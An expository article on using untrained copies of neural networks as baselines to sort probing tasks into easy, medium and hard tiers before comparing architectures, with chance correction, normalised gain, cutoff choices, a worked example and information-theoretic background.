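# Sorting probe tasks by difficulty with untrained-model baselines to compare neural architectures

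## Probes, untrained networks and the trouble with raw scores

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on the internal states of a neural network to find out whether some property of the input can be read from them. The property might be the tense of a verb or the polarity of a molecule. People often use probe scores to compare networks of different designs, but untrained networks often support high scores too, and some designs do so far more than others. One response is to probe an untrained copy of each network first and use its scores to grade the tasks as easy, medium or hard before comparing the trained networks. No single paper appears to lay out the whole grading procedure, but its parts exist in separate lines of work.

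### Training and scoring a probe

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The architecture is the kinds of layer, their sizes and how they connect. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

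To probe a network, researchers freeze its weights, run labelled inputs through it and store the representations. They then fit the probe on some of these representations and score it on the rest. The labels can be unrelated to the network's original task. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from its hidden layers.

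The simplest common probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the frozen representation, $W$ has one row of weights per possible label, $b$ is a list of offsets, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting changes only $W$ and $b$. Alain and Bengio compare such probes to thermometers, which take a reading without altering the thing they measure. Fitting one is also a convex problem, so a low score can't come from the fit getting stuck in a poor local optimum. Other researchers use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a probe with a hidden layer of its own, which can pick up properties that a linear probe would miss but can also do more of the work unaided.

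Probes that predict labels are usually scored by accuracy, the share of held-out examples they get right. With two classes, some papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes that predict numerical properties are usually scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that (scikit-learn documentation, *r2_score*).

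The chance level is the score a probe can get without using the input. It is 0.5 for AUROC and about 0 for R², but for accuracy it depends on the labels. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Always guessing the most common label scores 50% on the tense task, where the probe chooses between past and present, and 5% on the top-constituent task, where it picks the sentence's top-level grammatical pattern from twenty options.

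### What survives a random network

Random initialisation means that the software draws a network's starting weights at random from a chosen distribution. An untrained twin has the same architecture as the trained model but keeps its random starting weights, and it is probed in the same way. Its untrained score is its held-out score, averaged over several draws of the weights.

Studies differ in how many random networks they use and in the distribution from which they draw the weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, report two random networks, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, average over five, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 re-initialisations of the language model BERT. The choice of distribution can affect scores a lot. When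 Wieting and Kiela drew a recurrent network's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, instead of their usual narrow uniform range, its average score over ten tasks fell from 81.8 to 69.4.

One might expect an untrained twin to score at chance. It usually doesn't, because random weights don't produce random outputs. The draw happens once. After that the network is a fixed function, and inputs that differ generally come out different. For a purely linear layer the point takes two lines of algebra. Let $h = Ax$, where $x$ is the input and $A$ is a random matrix with at least as many rows as columns. Such a matrix almost certainly has a left inverse $A^{+}$, so for any linear probe $V$ on the raw input there is a probe $W = VA^{+}$ on the representation with

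$$Wh = VA^{+}Ax = Vx.$$

A linear probe can recover everything from the random layer's output that it could recover from the layer's input. Nonlinear steps complicate this, but *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that networks of random layers preserve the metric structure of the data well enough to allow stable recovery of the original input.

Random layers can even improve a probe's accuracy. Alain and Bengio placed probes along a small, untrained image network for handwritten digits, and the test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Wieting and Kiela cite a likely reason, Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes become easier to separate with a linear boundary once a nonlinear map has spread the data over many dimensions.

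How much information about a sentence an untrained encoder preserves depends on its architecture. One task by Conneau and colleagues is to identify which of 1,000 mid-frequency words a sentence contains. They gave the same pre-trained word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) to three untrained encoders. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence word by word in both directions. The one that keeps the maximum of each dimension across the sentence scored 88.8%, while the one that keeps only the final state scored 43.8%. The third, a gated convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding windows, scored 17.1%. Since none of the encoders was trained, the spread of more than 70 points comes from their design alone.

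The effect also appears beyond the small networks of 2018. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful individual dimensions in three language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, without training a probe. Randomly initialised versions still reach an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models. The paper attributes the excess over 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random projections. In chemistry, training can make almost no difference to probe scores. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) found that an untrained copy of a molecule-design network scored within 0.005 of the trained one when probed for drug-likeness.

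### Why 90% and 70% don't compare

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell from the number alone. In a real example from Conneau and colleagues, a linear probe on a max-pooling LSTM trained on SkipThought (predicting the next sentence from the current one) scores 90.1% on tense and 70.5% on top constituents.

| | Tense | Top constituents |
|---|---|---|
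| Trained score | 90.1 | 70.5 |
| Chance level | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained score minus chance | 40.1 | 65.5 |
| Untrained score | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| Trained score minus untrained score | 1.4 | 1.7 |

On raw accuracy, the network looks 20 points better at tense than at top constituents. Measured from chance, it looks 25 points better at top constituents. Measured from the scores of its untrained version, it improves by almost the same amount on both tasks, and training seems to have helped little with either. The average of the two trained scores, 80.3, is no more helpful, since the untrained version already averages 78.8.

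The last row of the table is the gain, which is the trained score minus the untrained score for the same architecture and task. It separates what changed during training from what was there at the start. Gains still aren't perfectly comparable across tasks, because a network that starts at 88.7 has less room to improve than one that starts at 68.8.

Raw scores cause the same problem when we compare architectures. Conneau and colleagues also trained their encoders to translate English into German. On the tense task, again with a linear probe, the max-pooling LSTM then scored 89.1% and the convolutional network 89.5%, which for most purposes is a tie. Untrained versions of the two networks scored 88.7% and 78.2%, so training added 0.4 points for the LSTM and 11.3 for the convolutional network.

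It would be too quick to say that the convolutional network learned far more about tense. Averaging the word vectors, with no encoder at all, already gives 87.8%. The random convolutional layers had scrambled about ten points' worth of information that the input offered, and most of the gain was training winning it back. Measured from the averaged word vectors, the two trained networks are 1.3 and 1.7 points up. The gain describes what training changed inside a given network, which isn't the same as what the network adds to its input. (Floors built from simple inputs address that second question.)

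These figures also need some care because Conneau and colleagues do not report how much they vary across random draws. In addition, the untrained convolutional network has identical scores for the linear and MLP probes on nine of the ten tasks, which happens for no other encoder and looks like a copying error. The contrast still holds with the MLP probe, where the trained networks score 90.5% and 90.4% and their untrained counterparts score 89.2% and 78.2%, respectively.

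### How untrained encoders entered language probing

Fixed random layers are nearly as old as neural networks. Wieting and Kiela trace them to perceptrons of the early 1960s. Reservoir computing, which came later, feeds data into a fixed random recurrent network and trains only the final readout, which is very close to probing an untrained copy of a model. In May 2018, Conneau and colleagues listed an untrained version of each of their encoders alongside the trained ones. A few months later, Zhang and Bowman studied why untrained networks do so well.

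They mainly asked which training objective teaches an LSTM the most syntax, and they held the source of the training text fixed while comparing translation, language modelling, SkipThought and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of newspaper text. They then repeated the test with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe's training sentences.

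| Probe training data | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained model | Gap | Commonest tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 81.8 |

The last column shows a baseline that ignores context and gives each word the tag it most often had in the probe's training set. With all the data, the untrained network easily beats that baseline and comes close to the best trained model, a bidirectional language model. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the untrained network and its untrained embedding layer (79.5%) both fall below the baseline, while the trained model's accuracy barely changes. On a harder task, which assigns each word one of 1,327 detailed grammatical categories, the gap between the trained and untrained networks also grows with less data, from 7.7 points to 21.9.

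Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. If an untrained state preserves the identity of the neighbouring words, a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags, without any help from the network. They checked this by training probes to name the word a few positions away. Untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. Training had apparently thrown away some exact detail about the neighbours and kept more of what matters for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, later put the general point in one line: on a lossless encoding, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task. (Their control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, measure how much a probe can memorise.)

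The amount of probe data can also determine whether training an encoder appears to help or hurt. With the full probe set, an autoencoder trained on 15 million sentences scored 93.1%, against 93.8% for the untrained encoder. With 1% of the probe data, the trained encoder scored 82.3% and the untrained one 74.5%. Someone who saw only the full-set scores would conclude that autoencoding taught the network nothing about parts of speech, or did slight harm.

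Wieting and Kiela measured how much well-known trained sentence encoders gain over random ones. They built three random encoders on top of pre-trained word vectors: a single random projection followed by pooling, a random LSTM, and an echo state network, which is a recurrent network tuned so that old inputs fade away. With a logistic-regression classifier on top, InferSent, which needs large amounts of annotated data, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points over ten tasks. SkipThought, which took around a month to train, averaged 0.4 points below that random encoder.

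That comparison slightly favours the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela picked the best of the three separately for each task and SkipThought relied on older word vectors. The random encoders also used word vectors that were already trained. When Wieting and Kiela randomised those as well, the best random encoders' scores fell by 5.4 points on average. Scores from a partly trained network and a fully random one therefore measure different things, and papers don't always make clear which kind of "untrained" baseline they used.

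Among the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, the random encoders did best on those that depend on spotting certain words. The random projection identified the word in a sentence 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. The projection ignores word order, and it scored 49.8%, no better than chance, at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped. On that task, the echo state network scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%.

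One result disagrees sharply with the earlier paper. In the "odd man out" task, the probe must detect whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with another word. Conneau and colleagues had reported 73.0% for their untrained max-pooling LSTM with a linear probe, and suggested that the architecture had some unexplained bias. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM, also with max pooling, scored 49.7%, which is chance. A likely cause is padding, the zeros that software adds to short sentences to make all sentences in a batch the same length. Wieting and Kiela show that taking the maximum over those zeros leaves a trace in the vectors, and that this trace happens to correlate with the labels in several sentiment and opinion datasets. Neither paper tests this on the odd-man-out task, so the explanation is a guess. If it is right, the 73.0% reflected a quirk of the data pipeline, and untrained scores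 can reflect such quirks as readily as information from the input.

Wieting and Kiela quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, whose work popularized random features in machine learning, on two reactions to such features solving a problem. In a good mood, one marvels at how powerful the features are, but in a more somber mood, one thinks "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." Grading tasks by difficulty depends on the somber reading, which treats the untrained score as a fact about the task. Zhang and Bowman's results are a reason not to take that reading too literally, since the same tagging task looks easy with 40,000 labelled sentences and hard with 400.

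## How untrained scores sort tasks into tiers

A difficulty grade therefore describes a task together with a particular probe and its training data. Once researchers have settled those, the grading takes six steps:

1. Build several untrained twins of each architecture, which differ only in their random seed.
2. Probe the twins on every task and average each architecture's scores over its seeds.
3. Correct the averages for chance.
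4. Choose a reference model, meaning the untrained network or pool of networks whose corrected scores decide the tiers.
5. Set two cuts and assign every task to the easy, medium or hard tier.
6. Probe the trained models and report their trained scores, gains and normalised gains within each tier.

No published study appears to have set such cuts for probe tasks, so there are none to borrow.

The first five steps need no trained model. A S and colleagues had lost the trained weights behind their analysis of a molecule-design network, but they could still run their untrained control because it "needs only the architecture, not a checkpoint". Researchers can therefore fix the tiers before anyone has seen a trained score. This seems well worth doing, since they might otherwise be tempted to adjust a cutoff until the architecture they favour wins the hard tier. Jiang (2026) took a similar precaution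 in *Refit the Probe*, a study of what probes reveal about small sequence models, by writing down the pass/fail rule for each of six tests before training any model for that test.

### Probing the twins in the same way

Probing trained and untrained models the same way involves more than using the same probe. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which examines how audio-language models handle the rhythm and intonation of speech, also uses the same input pipeline, pooling, optimisation settings and cross-validation splits for its random baseline, so that only the encoder's weights differ.

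Using the same probe settings for trained and untrained networks can still make the comparison unfair. Linear probes usually carry a penalty on large weights, and a fixed penalty constrains the probe more when the features vary less. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), random image networks produced features with 14 to 29 times less total variance than pretrained ones. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it raised the R² of an untrained DINOv3 network from 0.33 to 0.66, but raised the pretrained score only from 0.88 to 0.91. With tier cutoffs at 0.6 and 0.2, this change would move the task from medium to easy. Choosing each network's penalty by the same procedure is fairer than giving both the same penalty.

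Reading different architectures at the same point also takes some care. Jiang compares transformers with Mamba, a network that updates a running state as it reads. In both, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, but the Mamba software returns the new output and the earlier total separately, so anyone who stores only the total is one block behind. The relative error is 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end, and the software gives no warning.

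Papers often report the best layer, but several layers may tie. Jiang takes the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. Whichever rule a paper uses should also apply to the untrained twins, because comparing the trained model's best layer with an arbitrary layer of the twin would inflate the gain.

A single untrained twin isn't enough, because *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that scores from two random draws of the same network differ by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

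### Chance correction, gain and normalised gain

Let $u$ be the untrained score, $t$ the trained score, $c$ the chance level and $C$ the ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The procedure uses three formulas:

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{u - c}{1 - c}, \qquad \text{gain} = t - u, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{t - u}{C - u}.$$

The corrected score $\tilde{u}$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. It equals $2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$ for tasks scored by AUROC and is simply R² for tasks scored by R².

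*BASS* (2026), a benchmark of musical understanding, corrects accuracy in the same way because averaging raw accuracies across tasks with different chance levels is invalid. Jiang applies the correction to probes on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones (two classes), composing permutations (six) and measuring the nesting depth of brackets (eleven). A raw accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0.50 on the first task, 0.70 on the second and about 0.73 on the third.

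The accuracy of the correction depends on the value of $c$. Jiang uses one over the number of classes, which for bracket depth is 1/11, or 0.09. But some depths are more common than others at a given position, and Jiang's control probe, trained on shuffled labels, scored about 0.24. The formula turns that 0.24 into 0.17, so a probe that had found nothing in the network would come close to the medium tier. Setting $c$ from the label frequencies or a shuffled-label probe is safer than using the number of classes.

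Normalised gain doesn't depend on the chance score $c$, because correcting every score for chance divides both the numerator and the denominator by $1 - c$, which cancels. The same correction does change plain gain. A gain of 0.10 is a fifth of the range between chance and a perfect score on a balanced binary task, but only about a tenth on a task with twenty equally common labels.

The ceiling is harder to estimate. It can be below 1 because labels contain errors and inputs don't always determine the answer, though many comparisons would set it to 1. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), which uses simulated robots, first measures how well each physical quantity can be recovered from the raw sensor data. Without this step, a task with unpredictable labels will look hard because the untrained score will be at chance, even though no amount of training will help. A ceiling estimate can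 also be too low, and Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that this inflates the normalised score.

Garg's experiments also show why it can be worth dividing by headroom. He measured how much a network's hidden states added to a floor built from simple inputs, rather than to an untrained twin. The network recovered about 95% of the available headroom both before and after the data shifted. Because the headroom itself fell from 0.62 to 0.33, the raw gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which on its own would suggest that the representation had deteriorated.

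Gains can also be negative. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), pretraining raised the score by 10.2 points on CHB-MIT, a dataset of brain recordings, but lowered it on another, CAUEEG. A tier average can hide negative gains, so the individual gains should be available too.

### Choosing the reference model

Sorting each architecture's tasks by the scores of its own untrained twin works badly for tiers, although gains should always be measured against that twin. A task might be easy for one architecture and medium for another, and the two "easy" averages would then cover different tasks. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It probes two networks on data from particle detectors. On one task, the random PointNet was already especially effective, while training helped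 the ResNet more.

Comparing architectures requires using the same task tiers for every model. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) computes each question's tier once and copies it into every model's results, so that one model's missing answers can't shift a tier boundary. Its tiers come from biological taxonomy, but the same procedure would work just as well for probe tasks.

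A single untrained network can sort tasks into tiers, but the tiers may reflect that network's quirks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, decoded visual features from untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Both networks gave the same order, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture, but their accuracies differed widely. On images of a large letter built from copies of a small one, the probe could name either letter with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% from ResNet-50. Chance was 4.3%, so the chance-corrected scores are over 0.58 and about 0.22. Two researchers who picked different reference networks would agree on the order of difficulty but could easily disagree on which tasks belong in the hard tier.

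Single-model tiers are common outside probing. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) sorts 3,675 medical questions into five bins by the pass rate of one language model, QwQ-32B, and reports other models' results by bin. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office work, tested whether tiers set with one model hold for another. It set the tiers with Sonnet 5 and ran GLM 5.3 on 240 tasks. Average scores fell from tier to tier almost everywhere. This is encouraging, but both models were trained, and difficulty rankings may be more similar across capable models than across random networks of different designs.

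The third option is to pool several untrained networks. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) pooled nine (three architectures with three seeds each) to anchor a scale for speech models. They measured how closely the distances between vowels inside a network match the acoustic distances, rather than probing for a label, but the arithmetic is the same as for normalised gain. The untrained pool scored 0.50 and the ceiling was almost exactly 1, so the pretrained models' score of 0.90 was 80% of the way from the pool to the ceiling. Hand-designed spectral features were already 71% of the way, so headroom above an untrained network isn't the same as headroom above the input. Khaous and Wisniewski chose not to anchor the scale on the models under comparison, because that would express each effect as a fraction of itself.

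A sensible way to pool untrained scores for tiers is to average the seeds within each architecture first and then average across architectures, so that a family with many variants doesn't count more than the others. The resulting tiers still describe only the architectures in the pool. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark in which language models repair GPU code, built its tiers from the results of six models, and a seventh model left out of the pool solved just half of the tasks in the easiest tier. A new architecture's untrained scores may likewise not fit tiers built without it.

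### Where to cut

Fixed cuts are thresholds chosen in advance, such as 0.6 and 0.2 on the corrected score. Probing studies already use such thresholds for yes-or-no decisions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a task as decodable if the right label is among the probe's top ten guesses at least 10% of the time and the probe beats a control with shuffled labels by at least 5 points. *ConCuR* (2025) sorts GPU coding tasks into three tiers. A task is easy if a reference model's reasoning averages under 4,000 tokens and hard if it averages over 8,500, which gives 37 easy, 114 medium and 49 hard tasks.

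Fixed cutoffs mean the same thing from one study to the next, but they can produce tiers of uneven size. *CUDABeaver* sorted 208 tasks into five tiers, with none in the second and 91 in the last.

Quantile cuts avoid this by putting, say, a third of the tasks in each tier. They depend only on the order of the untrained scores, so reference models that rank tasks in the same order, as AlexNet and ResNet-50 did for colour, shape and texture, will produce the same tiers however much their scores differ. However, a task's tier then depends on which other tasks are in the suite. Ties are also a problem. In *EvoCowork*, all twelve document tasks in the top tier had a reference score of zero, so a tie-break had to separate them from the tier below. The order failed to hold with the second model only at that boundary. Untrained scores often cluster near chance, and a quantile cut through the cluster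 would separate tasks mostly by noise.

The third approach is to call a task hard if a significance test can't distinguish its untrained score from chance. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) has most of what this would need. It compares untrained and pretrained copies of AlexNet over 20 matched initialisations and tests a baseline against the 50% chance level.

But significance depends on the number of test examples. Suppose a balanced binary task has an untrained accuracy of 0.52. With 1,000 test examples, the one-sided 5% threshold is about 0.526, so the task counts as hard. With 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.508 and the task leaves the hard tier, though the network and the score are the same. The order of averaging also matters. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), which compares a robot's action codes with brain recordings, sets its threshold at the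 95th percentile of 100 random encoders. The threshold is 0.415 if the percentile is taken in each of four recording sessions and then averaged, but 0.391 if the sessions are averaged first. A control with a score of 0.409 fails under the first method and passes under the second.

A significance test also gives no natural boundary between medium and easy. Fixed cutoffs look like the best default for comparing architectures. A significance test can then be used to check tasks near the bottom of the score range, and a second set of cutoffs to check whether the conclusions hold.

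### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two architectures, A and B, are tested on six binary tasks with a chance level of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1.00. The reference score for each task is the average of the two untrained models' scores. Tasks with a corrected score of at least 0.6 are easy, those from 0.2 up to 0.6 are medium, and the rest are hard.

| Task | A untrained | B untrained | Pooled, corrected | Tier | A trained | B trained |
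|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | Easy | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | Easy | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.32 | Medium | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.28 | Medium | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.03 | Hard | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Hard | 0.66 | 0.73 |

For task 2, the pooled score is (0.88 + 0.76)/2 = 0.82, and the correction gives (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. Averaging within the tiers then gives:

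| Tier | Trained, A | Trained, B | Gain, A | Gain, B | Normalised gain, A | Normalised gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.130 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Hard | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| All six | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.140 | 0.190 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A has the higher overall mean, 0.842 to 0.825, but B scores higher on the hard tier, 0.745 to 0.680. B also gains more in every tier, partly because it starts lower and has more room to improve. When we divide each gain by that room, A comes out ahead on the easy and medium tasks. The firmest conclusion here is that B does better on the hard tasks, since it leads there on all three measures. On the other tasks, which network is better depends on whether we compare final scores, gains, or gains as a share of the room to improve.

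Normalised gain is also sensitive to small errors when the untrained score is near the ceiling. If A's untrained score on task 1 were off by 0.03 in either direction, its normalised gain could be from 0.60 to 0.82. The same error on task 5 gives a range of only 0.33 to 0.41.

Now suppose B's twin alone is the reference model. Task 2 has a corrected score of (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.52, so it moves from easy to medium. The medium averages become 0.903 for A and 0.843 for B. A still leads by 0.06, so in this case changing the reference model does not change which architecture scores higher.

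With B as reference, Task 4's corrected score is exactly 0.20, so it should stay in the medium tier under the rule above. But in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.60 − 0.50 comes out slightly below 0.10, and a script that doesn't round first will put the task in the hard tier. B's lead in the hard tier would then shrink from 0.065 to 0.023.

If we sorted each architecture's tasks by its own untrained twin's scores, A would have two medium tasks and B would have three. A's lead in the medium tier would fall from 0.060 to 0.027, only because B's average would include its strong result on task 2.

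Splitting the ranked tasks into thirds would give the original tiers whether the reference is A, B or the pool, since both twins rank the tasks in the same order. But adding three very easy tasks to the suite would move tasks 1 and 2 to medium and task 4 to hard.

### What tiers add to a table of gains, and what they lose

A table of gains already shows that B learned more than A on every task. Tiers also show where each architecture is strong and how much the overall result depends on the mix of tasks. A leads overall in the example, but with twice as many hard tasks and the same averages within each tier, B would lead by 0.805 to 0.801. Neither mix is the correct one, so a single average partly reflects the preferences of whoever assembled the suite.

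Real architectures can also change rank between tasks. On bracket depth at the first layer, Jiang's trained transformers led with a corrected score of 0.99, against 0.81 for Mamba and 0.73 for an LSTM. On permutations at the last layer, the transformers trailed with 0.91, against about 1.00 for both of the others. Jiang compares task types and layers and doesn't grade the tasks by difficulty, but averaging across all of them would hide the same sort of reversal.

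The easy tier also identifies tasks on which a high score means little. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed language models at training step 0. On three families of number-comparison tasks, the probe scored 0.86 to 0.89, or roughly 0.72 to 0.78 after correcting for a chance level of 0.5. The cuts above would place all three in the easy tier. According to the paper, the probe learns a value for each number from the identity of its token, so a high score is not evidence that the model itself compares the numbers.

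Tiers hide how much scores differ. Corrected scores of 0.61 and 0.95 get the same label, while 0.59 and 0.61 get different ones. Six tasks don't much need tiers, because readers can take in the whole table, or a plot of each task's gain against its untrained score. B's advantage on hard tasks is also based on only two tasks. Tiers are more useful with dozens of tasks, though the scores for each task still belong in an appendix. It also helps to use separate random seeds for assigning tiers and computing gains, because otherwise an untrained score that is low by chance would make both the task look harder and its gain look larger.

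### The nearest published gradings

The closest match in probing is *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). It uses CIFAR-10, Sketch and Quickdraw as image datasets of low, medium and high difficulty, and compares families of vision models on each. Choosing a better layer or module to probe helps little on CIFAR-10 and much more on the harder datasets. However, the paper orders the datasets by the average probing error of pretrained models, and it uses no untrained versions of those models or numerical cutoffs between tiers.

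Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, also graded their datasets by difficulty before comparing training methods. They used the higher of two accuracies, one from a network trained from scratch and the other from a linear classifier on frozen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This measures how hard a dataset remains after training, whereas an untrained score measures how much is readable before training, so the two could differ for a task that starts at chance but is quick to learn.

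Grading the difficulty of tasks with trained models can be criticized as circular. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* bases its tiers on taxonomy to avoid calling a question hard just because models struggle with it. But tiers based on design can be wrong about difficulty. *ConCuR* notes that KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, assigns levels by the structure of the code, and that every model in its comparison did worse on level 1 than on level 2. Untrained scores are a compromise between these approaches. They are measured without using any trained model, but they still depend on the architectures in the reference pool.

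## What theory says an untrained score measures

A probe's score on an untrained network depends on three quantities: how much information about the target the input contains, how much of that information the probe can extract, and how much the network's computation helps the probe extract it. The score can therefore be high even though random weights can't contain knowledge about verbs or molecules.

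### No network adds information

Let $X$ be the input, $T$ the target of the probe and $h = f(X)$ the representation. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, is

$$I(T; h) \le I(T; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It holds for every function $f$, whatever its weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it. If different sentences always get different representations, the network is an invertible function and the two sides are equal. BERT's states then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, a result the paper presents under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT".

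The same argument applies to an untrained network with the same architecture. If the trained and untrained networks are both invertible, training adds no information about any task. Real networks lose information when they pool many vectors into one or pass them through a narrow layer, but they can never create any.

Probe scores differ anyway because probes are limited. For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two random bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1, the input determines the target completely, yet a linear regression on the bits has an R² of 0. Adding a single ReLU unit, $r = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, raises R² to 1 because the target equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2r$. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units would almost certainly raise it to 1 too. If the target is instead whether 50 bits contain an odd number of ones, the input still determines it,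 but no random layer of practical size would let a linear probe predict it.

An untrained score therefore measures how easily a probe can extract the relevant information from the output of random layers. A high score proves that the layers preserved this information, but a low score can occur either because they lost it or because they kept it in a form the probe couldn't easily use.

*Conditional probing* (2021) uses a version of information that takes the probe's limits into account. V-information is the amount by which a representation lowers the best log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) that a chosen family of probes, $V$, can achieve. Unlike mutual information, it can go up as a network processes its input. Garg shows that for numerical targets it reduces to a familiar quantity. If the probe's predictions are Gaussian with a variance fixed at ½, log loss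 is squared error plus a constant, so

$$I_V(h \to T) = \text{Var}(T) - \text{MSE}_h = \text{Var}(T)\, R^2_h.$$

The untrained R² is the share of the target's variance that this family of probes can explain using the outputs of random layers of this design. The gain is the change in that share after training.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

An untrained twin is only one possible reference point. Garg instead places each probe score between an input floor and a ceiling, neither of which involves a network. Let $O$ be a declared set of simple inputs, such as the length of a sentence. Then

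$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid X)]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

These are the best possible R² from the simple inputs and from the full input. The headroom is the gap between them, and the score becomes

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

$U$ has the same form as normalised gain, with the floor in place of the untrained score. A probe can score below the floor, which makes $U$ negative. A probe's score is evidence of something beyond the simple inputs only if it is above the floor.

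Suppose the target depends on the simple inputs and on a hidden variable $Z$ that the network has to infer. Garg proves two upper bounds on the headroom:

$$\frac{E[L^2\, \text{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{M^2\, I(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\text{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the target changes with $Z$, $M$ limits how much it can change in total, and the mutual information is in nats (units of about 1.44 bits). The first bound shrinks when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The second bound shrinks when the input carries little information about the hidden variable, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. He calls this weak identification.

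Garg tested the scheme on small transformers that learned to do meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. In each example, the network receives the estimates and sampling variances from 32 studies of the same effect and has to predict the underlying effect. The right weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is its sampling variance and $\tau^2$ is how much the true effects vary between studies. The network is not given $\tau^2$ and must infer it from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the summed weights, and the simple inputs are the sampling variances alone. Because he generated the data himself, Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly.

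He then shifted the data so that sampling noise, rather than real variation between studies, accounted for most of the scatter. For the largest network, the results were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered ($U$) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

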